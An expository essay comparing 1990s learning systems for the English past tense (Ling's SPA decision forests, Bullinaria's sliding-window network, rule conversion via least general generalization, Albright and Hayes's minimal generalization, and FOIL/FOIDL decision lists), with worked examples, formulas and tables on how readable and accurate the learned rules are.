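Ling answered that there would then be no reason to study different learning algorithms. Examples alone do not determine the output for a new case. Every learning program has a bias, a preference for some of the hypotheses that fit the examples over others, and it generalises well only if that bias suits the task. He showed this with an artificial problem in which the input and the output could each be *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, and the training examples never included the input *d*. He compared SPA with ID3, a standard program for growing decision trees, and with several small networks.

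| Training examples (number of copies) | ID3's output for *d* | SPA's output for *d* | Networks' output for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *a* (10), *b* to *b* (2), *c* to *c* (3) | *a* | *d* | Varied |
| *a* to *c* (10), *b* to *b* (6), *c* to *c* (7) | *c* | *c* | Varied |

ID3 gives the most common output. SPA compares the number of examples with that output to the number that copy the input, and follows the larger group. In the first set, all fifteen examples copy the input, so SPA copies *d*. In the second, 17 examples have the output *c* and 13 copy the input, so SPA answers *c*. The networks' answers changed with the way Ling coded the letters, and usually also with the random starting weights.

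There is no correct answer for *d*, so the test can't show that SPA is better in general. It does refute the idea that the data alone determine the answer. For verbs, a tendency to copy is clearly useful, because most of the stem reappears in the past tense. But Ling himself built the copying strategy into SPA, and a connectionist could likewise have designed a network with a more suitable bias.

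### Bullinaria's sliding window

John Bullinaria, a researcher at Edinburgh, did this within months. His *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs: Connectionism Fights Back* (1994) adapted a network he had built for reading aloud, which followed an earlier one called NETtalk. The older past-tense networks took in the whole verb at once, with each phoneme in its own slot, so they had to learn separately for each slot that *k* stays *k*. Bullinaria's network processes one phoneme at a time. The verb slides through a window 13 characters wide, and the network outputs whatever should replace the central character, using the six characters on either side as context. What it learns about *k* therefore applies wherever *k* occurs. A variable in a first-order rule has a similar effect, though the window limits how much of a long word the network can take into account.

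The past tense is often longer than the stem, so Bullinaria added two markers, `[]`, to the end of each stem. *Bar* becomes `bar[]`, which has five characters, while the past tense `bard` has four. One of the five positions must therefore produce a blank, and someone has to decide which. For NETtalk, people had made such decisions by hand. With $n_{in}$ input characters and $n_{out}$ output characters, the number of possible alignments is

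$$\frac{n_{in}!}{n_{out}!\,(n_{in}-n_{out})!}$$

For *bar* this is five. At each training step the program compares the network's current output with all five and trains towards the closest. At first the choice may be a poor one, for instance with *r* producing a blank and the first marker producing *r*. But *r* produces *r* in hundreds of other verbs, and their combined effect on the weights eventually makes the sensible alignment the closest. (With very small training sets this sometimes failed.)

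The network had 300 hidden units and usually learned its training verbs perfectly in 50 to 100 rounds. After training on 500 verbs, it got about 83% of new ones right, somewhat more than SPA had. One of its failures follows from the design and can be explained without examining the weights. The past tense of *spend* is *spent*, but the past tense of *expend* is *expended*. When the last marker is in the centre of the window, the six characters before it are `spEnd[` for both verbs, so the network receives the same input and cannot give the two different outputs required.

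Bullinaria proposed replacing the window with recurrent connections, which carry information forward from earlier in the word. Later networks did this. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) argues that encoder-decoder networks, which read the whole stem before producing the past tense, overcome most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task.

### Reading the defaults from outside

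Bullinaria also investigated what his network had learned by giving it inputs that were not verbs and recording the outputs, rather than by studying its weights. He began with each of the 36 phonemes without context. In a network trained on 1,000 verbs, 35 of the phonemes came out unchanged, as they should if the network had learned to copy the stem.

The exception was *sh*, for which a blank was slightly stronger than *sh* itself (0.81 against 0.67). Bullinaria traced this to two training verbs, *catch* and *teach*. UNIBET writes their last sound as *t* plus *sh*, and the *sh* disappears in *caught* and *taught*. He also found that rare phonemes had weak defaults. The network copied the vowel of *full*, which occurred only five times in training, but all the outputs were very low.

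He then presented each phoneme as if it were the last sound of a stem, followed by the two markers and the end of the word:

| Last sound | Default ending |
|---|---|
| *t*, *d* | An extra syllable, as in *extended* |
| *f*, *k*, *p*, *s*, *sh* | *t* |
| The vowel of *bet* | *t* |
| The 28 other phonemes | *d* |

This is almost the rule in a grammar book, and Bullinaria described such defaults as the basis of the network's "implicit production rules". No English verb in the training data ended in the vowel of *bet*, and of two other networks trained on different samples, one added *d* after that vowel and the other *t*. The table also contains a mistake that Bullinaria did not discuss. The network adds *d* after the *th* of *froth*, but English speakers say *frothed* with a *t* because this *th* is voiceless. No training verb ended in this *th* either. A rule about voiceless consonants would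 give the correct ending, but Bullinaria gave each phoneme a separate input unit, so the input did not show that this *th* has anything in common with *f* or *s*.

Such probing takes little effort and works on any model, however opaque. It can uncover a general tendency and sometimes, as with *sh*, a peculiarity that someone can trace to the data. But the defaults don't always determine the network's output. In the table, *k* takes *t* with almost no error, yet the same network left *risk* and *attack* unchanged when Bullinaria tested it on new verbs. It also turned *land* into something like *landi*, although it added the full syllable after *d* by default. Other sounds in the window had overridden the defaults, and the table doesn't show which sounds can do this or how often.

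A reader of a decision list can find out when "add *ed*" fails by looking at the clauses above it. With Bullinaria's network, the only way to find out was to try more verbs, and each result applied only to the verb tried. His questions were also much like those Berko asked children about *ricking*. If a child can answer *ricked* without having a rule, the network's *t* after *k* doesn't prove that it has one either.

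## Turning a decision forest into first-order rules

Bullinaria had to feed his network one sound after another to find out how it handled them. With SPA, a person can read the trees directly, but they repeat rules such as "add *d* after *n*" for each length of stem. Ling proposed to recover the general rule by reading position-specific rules off the trees and merging them. The resulting rules depend on how SPA grows the trees, especially on how it handles sounds that were not in the training data.

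### How SPA chooses what to test

SPA grows a separate tree for each output position with C4.5, Ross Quinlan's improved version of ID3, and each tree is built without using the others' results. Besides the layout with 15 slots, Ling used one from MacWhinney and Leinbach's network. This second layout alternates groups of three consonant slots with pairs of vowel slots and needs 18 trees.

At each branching point, C4.5 has to choose which slot of the stem to test. It measures how mixed the results are by their entropy,

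$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the examples with result $c$. The gain of a test is the amount by which it lowers the entropy on average. C4.5 divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is high when a test scatters the examples over many branches.

Ling's four spelled verbs show why the division matters. The past tenses *afforded* and *ate* begin with *a*, and *launched* and *left* begin with *l*, so the entropy for the first output letter is 1 bit. These are the scores for testing the first three letters of the stem:

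| Letter tested | *afford* | *eat* | *launch* | *leave* | Gain | Entropy of split | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | e | l | l | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Second | f | a | a | e | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Third | f | t | u | a | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first and third letters both separate the results perfectly, but the third does so by giving every verb its own branch, which is little better than memorizing the verbs. The learner therefore chooses the first letter, and this preference for small trees also keeps the rules short enough to read.

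### Sounds with no training example

Suppose the program has to form the past tense of *create*. The tree for the first letter has branches for *a*, *e* and *l*, but no training verb began with *c*. Ling calls the missing branch an empty leaf. Every test on a slot has 37 possible answers (36 phonemes and a blank), and a small set of verbs leaves many of them empty.

As in Ling's test with the missing input *d*, ID3 uses the most common result, and SPA uses either that or a copy of the input (Ling's "passthrough" default), whichever fits more examples. Here *a* and *l* are tied for most common, with two verbs each, so ID3 would begin the past tense of *create* with one of them. Copying is right for *afford*, *launch* and *leave* and wrong only for *eat*, so SPA keeps the *c* of *create*.

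Copying would be a bad default for the ending, because the last sound of *abandoned* is not in the stem at that position. SPA therefore repeats the count at every test, using only the examples that reached it, so the same tree can copy at one level and use the most common result at another. The choice of default matters most when there are few examples. After training on 50 regular verbs, SPA got 55% of new regular verbs right with both defaults and 30% with only ID3's default.

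Ling (1998), in *Issues in Comparing Symbolic and Connectionist Models*, credited the idea to the copying connections in MacWhinney and Leinbach's connectionist network.

The copying default also helps the reader, since one rule replaces dozens of branches:

*If the third input phoneme is X, then the third output phoneme is X.*

This looks like a first-order rule, and Ling wrote that the strategy gives the trees "some first-order flavor", but X stands for one phoneme in one slot rather than for the stem. A forest with 15 slots therefore needs a rule like this for each slot. The evidence for the rule is also indirect, because it applies exactly to the phonemes that never appeared in that slot in training.

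### From six rules to a template

To convert the forest, one first turns every path into a rule and puts the rules with more conditions ahead of those with fewer. (Otherwise "copy the fourth phoneme" would apply to *spring* before the program reached the rule that changes its vowel.) One then collects the rules that together produce a single verb. For *spring*, which is `sprIN` in UNIBET, Ling lists six:

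| Output position | Conditions on the stem | Output | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First phoneme is `s` | `s` | Copy |
| 2 | Second is `p` | `p` | Copy |
| 3 | Third is `r` | `r` | Copy |
| 4 | Second is `p`, fourth is `I`, fifth is `N`, sixth is blank | `&` | Exception |
| 5 | Fifth is `N`, sixth is blank | `N` | Copy |
| 6 | Fifth is `N`, sixth is blank | Blank | Exception |

The rule for position 6 is an exception even though it produces nothing. A regular verb ending in *ng* has a *d* there, as in *banged*, and this rule stops the program from adding it.

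Merging the six rules gives a template for the whole verb:

`X p Y I N _` becomes `X p Y & N _`

The *s* and the *r* turn into variables because the program only copies them and could copy any other phoneme in their place. The *p* stays because the rule for the vowel tests it. That test presumably separates *spring* from *string*, which has the same number of phonemes but becomes *strung*. The test was good enough for the verbs in the list, but no linguist would say that English verbs change *I* to *&* because their second sound is a *p*.

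The template still covers more than one verb. For the invented verb *spling*, X is *s* and Y is *l*, so the past tense is *splang*. Ling thought this form very plausible, and a person can see exactly where it comes from, which no one could do for *membled*.

However, merging can also make a set of templates give different answers from the forest it came from. The rule for position 6 adds no ending to any five-phoneme stem that ends in *ng*, so it would leave *belong* unchanged unless a longer rule overrode it. The template does not apply to *belong*, which has no *p*.

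The templates would do better in some cases. SPA once turned the invented verb *goav* into *wov*, which Ling attributed to *go* and *went*. The tree for the first phoneme output the *w* of *went*, while the other trees copied the rest of the stem. A template for *go* would require the stem to end after the vowel, so it would not apply to *goav*.

### Merging templates of different lengths

The regular verbs yield templates that are much alike. For stems ending in *n*, Ling gives these two, in which each $X_i$ is a phoneme:

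$$X_1X_2X_3\,n \rightarrow X_1X_2X_3\,n\,d$$
$$X_1X_2X_3X_4\,n \rightarrow X_1X_2X_3X_4\,n\,d$$

They differ only in the number of phonemes before the *n*. Ling replaces that number by a variable, which gives a single rule:

$$\text{For all } k:\quad X_1\dots X_k\,n \rightarrow X_1\dots X_k\,n\,d$$

He based this step on least general generalization, a method that Gordon Plotkin published in 1970. The least general generalization of two expressions is the most specific expression that covers both. The method compares the expressions piece by piece, keeps whatever matches, and puts a variable wherever they differ. If the same pair of differing pieces recurs, it gets the same variable.

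The method does not produce Ling's rule from just any description of the verbs. Take *plan* and *listen*, written as Prolog lists:

```
past([p,l,&,n],   [p,l,&,n,d])
past([l,I,s,6,n], [l,I,s,6,n,d])
```

Compared from left to right, no phoneme of one stem matches the phoneme in the same place in the other. The *n* of *plan* meets the fourth phoneme of *listen*, and the *n* of *listen* meets nothing. The least general generalization is

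```
past([A,B,C,D|Rest], [A,B,C,D,E|More])
```

where `Rest` and `More` stand for whatever remains of each list. This says that the past tense begins with the first four phonemes of the stem and then has at least one more. Both the *n* and the *d* are gone. But if one writes the same words backwards, the result is

```
past([n,A,B,C|Rest], [d,n,A,B,C|Rest])
```

Read backwards, this is Ling's rule for any stem of at least four phonemes, and comparing it with *own* would lower the minimum to two. The method finds the rule only after somebody has decided to describe stems by their endings, as Ling's notation does by writing each stem as a number of phonemes followed by *n*. That choice is sensible for English, but the method's success depends largely on it.

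Someone must also decide which templates to merge. Satur's *Symbolic Learning with Least Generalization using Bayes Rule* (1993) describes limitations of Plotkin's method, including its handling of negative examples and of concepts that need several alternative descriptions. The regular past tense needs three such descriptions. Merging the template for *n*, which adds *d*, with the template for *k*, which adds *t*, produces a template in which any stem takes some unspecified ending, and the comparison itself does not show that this is too general.

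### Sounds that share an ending

Merging the lengths leaves one rule for each final sound, so up to 36 rules, while a grammar book has three. To reduce them to three, the conversion has to group the sounds into classes such as voiced consonants.

Plotkin's method alone misses such classes. The rules for *n* and *b* both add *d* and differ only in the final sound, so the method replaces that sound with a variable and produces "add *d* after anything", which is wrong for *walk*. A rule broader than "after *n*" but narrower than "after anything" needs a name for a group of sounds, and SPA did not start with any. It received phonemes as separate symbols, and the symbols `n` and `b` do not show that both sounds are voiced.

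Ling says that further processing of SPA's rules leads to categories such as the stem and the voiced consonants, citing his 1993 article with Marinov. A program could collect all the sounds that take *d* into a class, which would shorten the rules. But the class would only be a list, so it could not determine the ending for a sound that none of the training verbs ended in, such as the *th* of *froth*. Bullinaria's network went wrong on this sound for the same reason.

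The list would not match the linguists' class either. It would include the vowels, since *play* takes *d*, and leave out *d* itself, which is voiced, since verbs ending in *d* take the extra syllable.

The alternative is to supply the phonetic facts. Ling had them, because he coded each consonant for his networks by ten features, including voicing. When he tried the same features on SPA, it got only 54% of new verbs right, against 76% with plain phoneme symbols, which carry no information about voicing.

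*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) describes a program that does form such classes automatically, though it starts from whole words rather than a forest. It first creates a rule for each verb that covers only that verb, such as "add *d* after *hug*". It then compares rules that make the same change and generalizes from them. From *hug* and *rub*, it forms a rule that adds *d* after any voiced stop (*b*, *d* or *g*), because that is the smallest class containing both *g* and *b* in the feature system the linguists gave it.

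The class includes *d*, so the rule makes the past tense of *need* end in two *d*s. Albright and Hayes had also given the program a list of sound sequences that cannot end an English word, including this one. By comparing its wrong answer with *needed*, the program infers that English inserts a vowel between the two *d*s. It similarly learns that *d* becomes *t* after a voiceless consonant. One rule that adds *d* then covers every regular verb, and two pronunciation rules adjust the ending where needed.

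This is a neater result than the three endings that Ling's conversion is meant to produce, and the program reached it without anyone choosing which rules to merge. But the program needed the feature system and the list of impossible sequences. It also produced many rules that never determine an answer because more reliable ones take precedence. Albright and Hayes called these rules "detritus" and had not removed them, so anyone who wanted to read the grammar would first have had to separate them from the rules that do determine answers.

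### Irregular verbs

Ling acknowledged that his merging step cannot compress most of the irregular templates, which remain tied to numbered positions. The vowel that changes is the second phoneme in *ring* but the fourth in *spring*. Unlike the templates for *n*, the templates for these two verbs may also contain different conditions, because the tree tests whatever separates each verb from others that resemble it in those positions, and *ring* and *spring* resemble different verbs.

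The general rule works only if the exceptions come first, as in Mooney and Califf's decision lists, because *run*, *win* and *begin* end in *n* but do not add *d*. Ling's ordering puts longer rules first, which normally ensures this, since a template for *run* must contain some condition beyond the final *n*. But the exceptions in a converted forest still refer to numbered slots.

Ling saw the difference between the two kinds of rule as an advantage. He thought the templates were somewhat like Pinker's associative memory for irregular verbs, since each template records what a group of similar verbs has in common. A single system of rules would then cover both regular and irregular verbs.

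Ling tested the irregular verbs on people. He trained SPA and a network on 140 irregular verbs, repeating the common ones more often, and then gave both 30 invented verbs that sounded irregular. They produced the same past tense for only four, including *mept* for *meep*. For 15 others, two native speakers found one of the answers strange, and 14 of those strange answers were the network's. Ling chose nine verbs for which both answers seemed plausible, and added three more after correcting the obvious errors. He then played recordings of both past tenses to a class of students, 34 of whom were native speakers. They preferred SPA's answer for five verbs and the network's for three, and had no reliable preference for the other four, including *splang* or *splung* for *spling*.

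SPA did at least as well as the network here, on verbs that were supposed to favour networks. (The corrections also helped the network more than SPA.) But the students were judging the output of the forest, and its answers do not look like the work of a tidy set of rules. These are the three invented verbs in *-ing*:

| Invented verb | SPA's past tense |
|---|---|
| *ning* | *ning* |
| *fring* | *frung* |
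| *spling* | *splang* |

In this experiment Ling used the layout with separate slots for consonants and vowels, so the vowel was in the same slot in all three verbs. The verbs' different lengths therefore cannot explain the different results, and the trees must have relied on the initial consonants. For *ning*, the students clearly preferred the network's *neng*.

Albright and Hayes's program finds irregular rules that do not depend on position, because it compares two verbs outwards from the sound that changes. In *ring* and *spring*, the changing vowel has *r* before it and *ng* after it, and whatever comes before the *r* can be a variable of any length, so the rule is to change the vowel between *r* and a final *ng*. Irregular verbs can therefore be compressed, but the compressed rule is less accurate because it also produces *brang* and *strang*.

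Albright and Hayes deal with this by giving each rule a score. If a rule applies to $n$ training verbs and is right for $x$ of them, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{x + 0.5}{n + 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{confidence} = \hat{p} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $z$ determines how much a small number of verbs counts against the rule. With $z = 1$, a rule that is right for 990 of 1,000 verbs scores 0.99, and one that is right for five out of five scores only 0.79. If the only relevant verbs are *ring*, *spring*, *bring* and *string*, the rule for *rang* is right for two of four and scores 0.25.

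The program then offers several past tenses for a new verb, each with the score of the best rule that produces it. This resembles people's mixed feelings about *splang* and *splung*, whereas Ling's template gives only *splang*. But the regular rules usually score much higher than the irregular ones, so the program would tend to rank *ringed* above *rang*, while Ling's order correctly gives *rang*. To form the past tenses of real verbs, Albright and Hayes's rules would also need a list of known irregular verbs.

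### No scores for the converted rules

It is not clear that anyone ever converted a whole forest. *Predicting Irregular Past Tenses* works through *spring* and the two templates for *n*, and Ling writes that one "can" apply the merging step and "possibly" generalize further. He seems more confident in his journal article of the same year, where he says that SPA's rules "can easily be further generalized into first-order rules" and again refers to the work with Marinov. Mooney and Califf described that work more cautiously, as an article that "discusses the possibility" of such a transformation.

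Neither of Ling's 1994 papers gives the number of rules before or after conversion, or tests the converted rules on new verbs. All his accuracy figures are for the forests. Treating the rule for *n* as a summary of the program that scored 76% is therefore an assumption, and the cases of *belong* and *goav* show how the two can differ.

The conversion may well have improved accuracy on very long verbs. The forests had few of them to learn from, while the merged rule applies even if the training data had no stem of that length. But merging could also have made the rules too general or put the exceptions in the wrong order. Ling had the verbs and the forests, and could easily have checked by running the rules on the same test sets and counting how often they agreed with the trees.

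### Changing the slots instead

Ling attributed the odd look of the trees' rules to the input format, pointing out that any learning system would have the same limitation if it received words as numbered slots. Arranging the slots differently before training could therefore also remove the repetition, and in 1998 he compared several arrangements.

One of them aligns the stems on the right, so that every stem ends in the same slot, and gives the regular ending two slots of its own. This takes 17 trees. Because the final *n* of *plan* is now in the same slot as the final *n* of *abandon*, "add *d* after *n*" needs to be learned only once, and Plotkin's method is unnecessary.

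But whoever prepares the data must first cut the ending off every regular verb and leave the two slots empty for every irregular one. Ling noted that this lets a program tell the two kinds of verb apart in the training data, information he had deliberately withheld in his original set-up.

The layout with consonant and vowel slots, which he had taken from the networks, turned out to suit rules poorly because it leaves gaps inside words. A blank may only mean that a syllable has fewer consonants than slots, so a rule would need further conditions to recognise the end of the word. When the phonemes instead follow one another from the left, a blank after *n* means that the verb has ended, and the rules in his conversion depend on this.

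He also gave SPA a sliding window like Bullinaria's, so the program grows a single tree instead of a forest and uses it for every phoneme in turn. A path through the tree can represent the rule that a blank becomes *d* when the sound to its left is *n*, for a stem of any length. This removes most of the reason for converting to first-order rules.

The window has to be wide, though. According to Mooney and Califf, Ling's extended 15 letters to either side so that it always contained the whole word, and it still couldn't handle an irregular verb longer than that. They represented words as lists instead of slots, because they thought it clearly preferable to learn first-order rules directly from the verbs.

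## Learning a short readable program directly from examples

Mooney and Califf first tried to learn such rules directly with FOIL and Golem, the best-known inductive logic programming systems of the time, and got no reasonable results from either. FOIL did better after its developer set up the task differently, but its programs had more than 40 clauses. FOIDL, a modified version of FOIL, produces shorter programs, mainly because their clauses are ordered.

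### How FOIL builds a clause

Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, described FOIL, which learns one clause at a time from positive examples, negative examples and tables of background facts. Each clause starts without conditions, so it covers every example. FOIL adds conditions, called literals, until the clause covers no negative examples. FOIL then removes the positive examples the clause covers and starts a new clause for the rest.

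To choose a literal, FOIL calculates how much it would raise the share of positive examples:

$$I(T) = -\log_2\frac{T_+}{|T|} \qquad\qquad \text{gain}(L) = s\,\bigl(I(T) - I(T')\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the set of cases that the unfinished clause covers, $T_+$ is the number of positive cases in $T$, and $T'$ is the set that remains after adding the literal $L$. The number of positive cases in $T$ that $L$ keeps is $s$. $I$ is high when positive cases are rare and zero when every case is positive.

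In one of Quinlan's examples, FOIL learns which points in a network are reachable from which others. At one stage the clause covers 18 positive and 54 negative cases, so $I$ is 2 bits. One literal would exclude every negative case and keep ten positive ones, for a gain of 20. Another would do the same but keep only six positive cases, for a gain of 12, so FOIL chooses the first.

FOIL also tidies its clauses after learning them, because Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Induction of Logic Programs*, wanted theories "that make sense to people". In their example, a program that sorts lists, FOIL had learned that if A has one element, G is the result of sorting the empty list, and B is A's element followed by G, then B is the sorted form of A. This is correct but hard to recognise, so FOIL simplifies it to a clause meaning that a list with one element is already sorted.

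### Why "add *ed*" took so many clauses

FOIL needs negative examples, and a list of verbs and their past tenses contains none. The usual remedy is to treat every pair that is not in the list as wrong, but this gives pairs such as *act* and *jumped*, which are too easy to rule out. The clause "the past tense is the stem plus some ending" covers most of the real pairs and hardly any of the wrong ones, so FOIL would probably accept it. That clause can confirm that *acted* is a possible past tense of *act*, but cannot produce it. To learn more, FOIL needs near misses such as *acheed* for *ache*, which a person has to make up.

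Quinlan avoided this problem in 1994 by describing each verb by its stem, the ending to remove and the ending to add. For *act*, the program removes nothing and adds *ed*, and for *arise* it removes *ise* and adds *ose*. A sample of 500 verbs has only 30 to 40 different endings, so the program can list the roughly 1,000 wrong combinations for each verb.

FOIL then quickly found the clause "remove nothing and add *ed*". But this is wrong for *bake* and *sing*, and FOIL cannot finish a clause that still covers negative examples. To exclude *bake*, it needed the condition that the stem does not end in *e*, but the closest condition it could express was that the stem has some ending other than *e*. *Bake* meets that condition too, because it can also be split into *b* and *ake*.

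So FOIL listed the permitted letters instead, with one clause that adds *ed* after *b*, another after *d*, and so on. Each clause is easy to read, but the rule is split into pieces, as in Ling's decision forest.

### Definitions and wrong answers

FOIL takes its background knowledge as a table of facts. For verbs, the table would have to list every way of splitting every string of letters, and there are at least $10^{21}$ strings of up to 15 letters. Mooney and Califf found it cumbersome to limit the table to words in the training data. FOIDL accepts a Prolog definition instead. The definition of `split` is short and works for words of any length because it is recursive. It can split a word after the first letter, and any split of the remaining letters also gives a split of the whole word.

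FOIDL also needs no negative examples. The user declares that the stem is the input and the past tense is the output, and FOIDL assumes that the training data include every correct output for each stem they contain. Mooney and Califf call this output completeness. If the data give only *acted* for *act*, any other output for *act* must be wrong, so FOIDL can run an unfinished clause on *act* and count the wrong outputs.

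An unfinished clause may have infinitely many answers, such as *act* followed by anything. FOIDL estimates the number of wrong ones as $u^v - p$, where $u$ is roughly the number of possible words (normally 1,000), $v$ is the number of unknown outputs, and $p$ is the number of correct answers that fit. A partly known output counts as a fraction. "*Act* plus something" has four parts, one of them unknown, so it counts as $1000^{1/4}$, or about 5.6 words. This estimate leads FOIDL to prefer clauses that keep the stem. It is crude, but according to Mooney and Califf the exact value of $u$ makes little difference.

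### Learning the last clause first

Rivest's *Learning Decision Lists* (1987) had already introduced decision lists for rules about fixed attributes and proved that a program can learn them efficiently. Some later programs learned the rules in the order they would apply. FOIDL learns them in reverse order, as Webb and Brkič had recommended in 1993, because learning programs tend to find general rules first, and those belong at the bottom of the list.

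The verbs *walk*, *jump*, *help*, *bake*, *like* and *sing* show how this works. The clause starts with no conditions, so each stem has 1,000 possible past tenses, one of which is right, and $I$ is $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97. FOIDL then adds the literal "the past tense is the stem plus some ending". This excludes *sing*, whose past tense is *sang*, but keeps the other five verbs, each with $1000^{1/5}$, or about 3.98, possible answers. $I$ falls to 1.99, and the gain is 5 × 7.97 = 39.9.

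FOIDL next has to choose the ending:

| Ending | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ed* | *walked*, *jumped*, *helped* | *bakeed*, *likeed* | 3 × 1.99 = 6.0 |
| *d* | *baked*, *liked* | *walkd*, *jumpd*, *helpd* | 2 × 1.99 = 4.0 |

It chooses *ed*. FOIL would now have to get rid of *bakeed* and *likeed*, but FOIDL ignores them, because clauses higher in the list can deal with those verbs. "Add *ed*" is therefore complete. (The formula that Mooney and Califf print for FOIDL multiplies by all the remaining cases instead of only the positive ones. It leads to the same choices here.)

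FOIDL removes the three verbs that the clause gets right and starts again with *bake*, *like* and *sing*. The best ending is now *d*. But the new clause will come before "add *ed*" in the list, where it would turn *walk* into *walkd*, and FOIDL does count errors on verbs that an already learned clause gets right. The new clause makes three of these errors and gives two correct answers, so $I$ is $\log_2(5/2)$, or 1.32. Requiring the stem to end in *e* removes all three errors, for a gain of 2 × 1.32 = 2.6. With the finished clause at the front, the list adds *d* after *e* and *ed* after anything else.

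Only *sing* is left. A clause normally has to cover at least two examples, so FOIDL memorizes the verb and puts it at the very top:

```
past([s,i,n,g],[s,a,n,g]) :- !.
```

With more verbs, the search can get stuck on the complicated rule that doubles the *b* of *grab* and never reach the rule that changes *y* to *ied*, which covers fewer verbs. FOIDL therefore discards a clause if it gets too many verbs wrong that the program already gets right, memorizes the verbs the clause was meant to cover, and moves on. If the clause gets only a few of those verbs wrong, FOIDL keeps it and looks for another clause to put in front of it to handle them. For instance, "change *y* to *ied*" gives the wrong past tense for *bay* and *delay*, so those verbs need an earlier clause.

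Quinlan's later system FFOIL, the subject of *Learning First-Order Definitions of Functions* (1996), also produces ordered clauses but learns the top one first. It took only about 7.5 minutes to learn from 500 verbs. But it tends to start with the most common ending, before it has any clauses above to handle the exceptions. It then has to add conditions to exclude them, and the resulting clause may cover only a few verbs.

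### Reading a learned program

Mooney and Califf print one program that FOIDL learned from 250 spelled verbs. It has seven clauses, and Prolog uses the first one that applies:

| Clause | If the stem | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends in *ep* | replace *ep* with *pt* |
| 2 | ends in *ry* | replace *y* with *ied* |
| 3 | ends in *ly* | replace *y* with *ied* |
| 4 | begins with *s* and ends in *m* | add *med* |
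| 5 | ends in *ur* | add *red* |
| 6 | ends in *e* | add *d* |
| 7 | is anything else | add *ed* |

Mooney and Califf do not discuss what the program does with particular verbs, but anyone can work it out by hand. These are the results for six verbs:

| Verb | Clause that applies | Program's answer | Correct past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sleep* | 1 | *slept* | *slept* |
| *play* | 7 | *played* | *played* |
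| *step* | 1 | *stpt* | *stepped* |
| *seem* | 4 | *seemmed* | *seemed* |
| *study* | 7 | *studyed* | *studied* |
| *murmur* | 5 | *murmurred* | *murmured* |

The learned program gets *sleep* right because the word has two *e*s. Clause 1 removes one, and the other remains in *slept*. *Step* has only one *e*, so the program's answer has no vowel. The program that Mooney and Califf wrote by hand avoids this error by testing for *eep*. The learned program does better on *play* because it changes *y* only after *r* or *l*, but the same restriction makes it fail on *study*, *deny* and *copy*.

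Clause 4 presumably comes from verbs like *slam* and *skim*. The initial *s* doesn't cause the *m* to double, but it separated the verbs in this sample well enough. A reader who notices this can predict that the clause will wrongly produce *screammed* and *stormmed*. Clause 5 is just as easy to fault, since *pour* and *tour* also end in *ur*.

Correcting an error can be harder than finding it. *Occur* doubles its *r* and *murmur* does not, because they are stressed on different syllables, which the spelling does not show. A person could add a clause for stems ending in *mur*, but the program could not learn the real rule without information about stress, which it was not given.

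All these predicted errors are certain only for verbs that FOIDL did not memorize. The memorized verbs come first in the full program, but Mooney and Califf left them out of the printed version. If *study* was one of the 250 training verbs, FOIDL may well have memorized it, and the answer would then be *studied*. Someone with the full program could look up which verbs were memorized.

### Clause counts and what they omit

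Mooney and Califf's evidence for readability consists of the sample program and two graphs, which show how many clauses and literals each system produced as it learned from more verbs in phonetic spelling. They compared FOIDL with FOIL and with IFOIL, a version of FOIDL that does not order its clauses. All three produced programs of similar size from a few verbs, but the programs from FOIL and IFOIL grew much faster than FOIDL's as the number of verbs increased.

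The comparison with IFOIL is more informative than the one with FOIL. IFOIL has the same background definitions as FOIDL and also relies on output completeness, so clause order must account for most of the difference in length. FOIL differs from FOIDL in several other ways, including its use of Quinlan's three-part description of the verbs.

The graphs also leave out the memorized verbs, each of which is a clause in the program. With 500 training verbs, FOIDL memorized 38 on average. Mooney and Califf excluded them because they wanted to compare how the systems generalize, and FOIL does not try to fit every training verb. That is reasonable, and a memorized verb is no harder to read than an entry in a dictionary's table of irregular verbs. But with the memorized verbs included, a complete FOIDL program has more than 40 clauses, so it is probably no shorter than FOIL's. It is easier to read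 because the general rules are few and are grouped at the bottom.

Neither graph shows whether anyone understood the programs. Mooney and Califf called them "very comprehensible" on their own judgement, after printing one example. *Learning First-Order Definitions of Functions* also calls FOIDL's definitions "compact and intelligible", but its author, Quinlan, was not a typical reader. He had invented FOIL, and Mooney had done most of the basic research for FOIDL while visiting Quinlan's university, with money from one of Quinlan's grants.

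Clark and Niblett objected that decision lists, which are ordered rules, are hard to understand because each rule depends on the ones before it. Segal and Etzioni (1994) repeated this objection in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules* and proposed using only homogeneous rules, whose accuracy stays the same whatever conditions one adds. The past-tense rule "add *ed*" is not homogeneous, because it is nearly always wrong for stems that end in *e*.

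Segal and Etzioni proved that, for rules about fixed attributes, every decision list has an equivalent list of homogeneous rules. The conversion splits each rule that is not homogeneous into one for cases that pass some test and one for cases that fail it, and repeats this as often as necessary. The resulting rules don't depend on their position in the list, but there may be many more of them. FOIL had a similar problem with verbs. Its clauses had to be correct on their own, and it had no way to express "does not end in *e*", so it needed a separate clause for each permitted letter.

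The choice is between a few rules that depend on one another and many independent ones. The dependence is a minor nuisance with seven clauses, since finding the answer for *play* takes six quick checks before the default applies, but Segal and Etzioni's objection would be serious for a list of several hundred.

### Direct learning or conversion

Mooney and Califf call direct learning "clearly preferable" to converting a forest. They don't argue for this, but their system suggests several reasons. FOIDL's rules are the program, so nobody has to check whether a conversion has changed the answers. It represents words as lists of letters, so it doesn't limit their length or need to merge rules for different positions. FOIDL also got more new verbs right than SPA did.

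But Mooney and Califf compared FOIDL with the forest, not with rules converted from it. No scores for converted rules were published, so "clearly" is too strong. A proper test would have been to train both systems on the same verbs, convert the forest to rules, and compare the length and accuracy of the two sets of rules.

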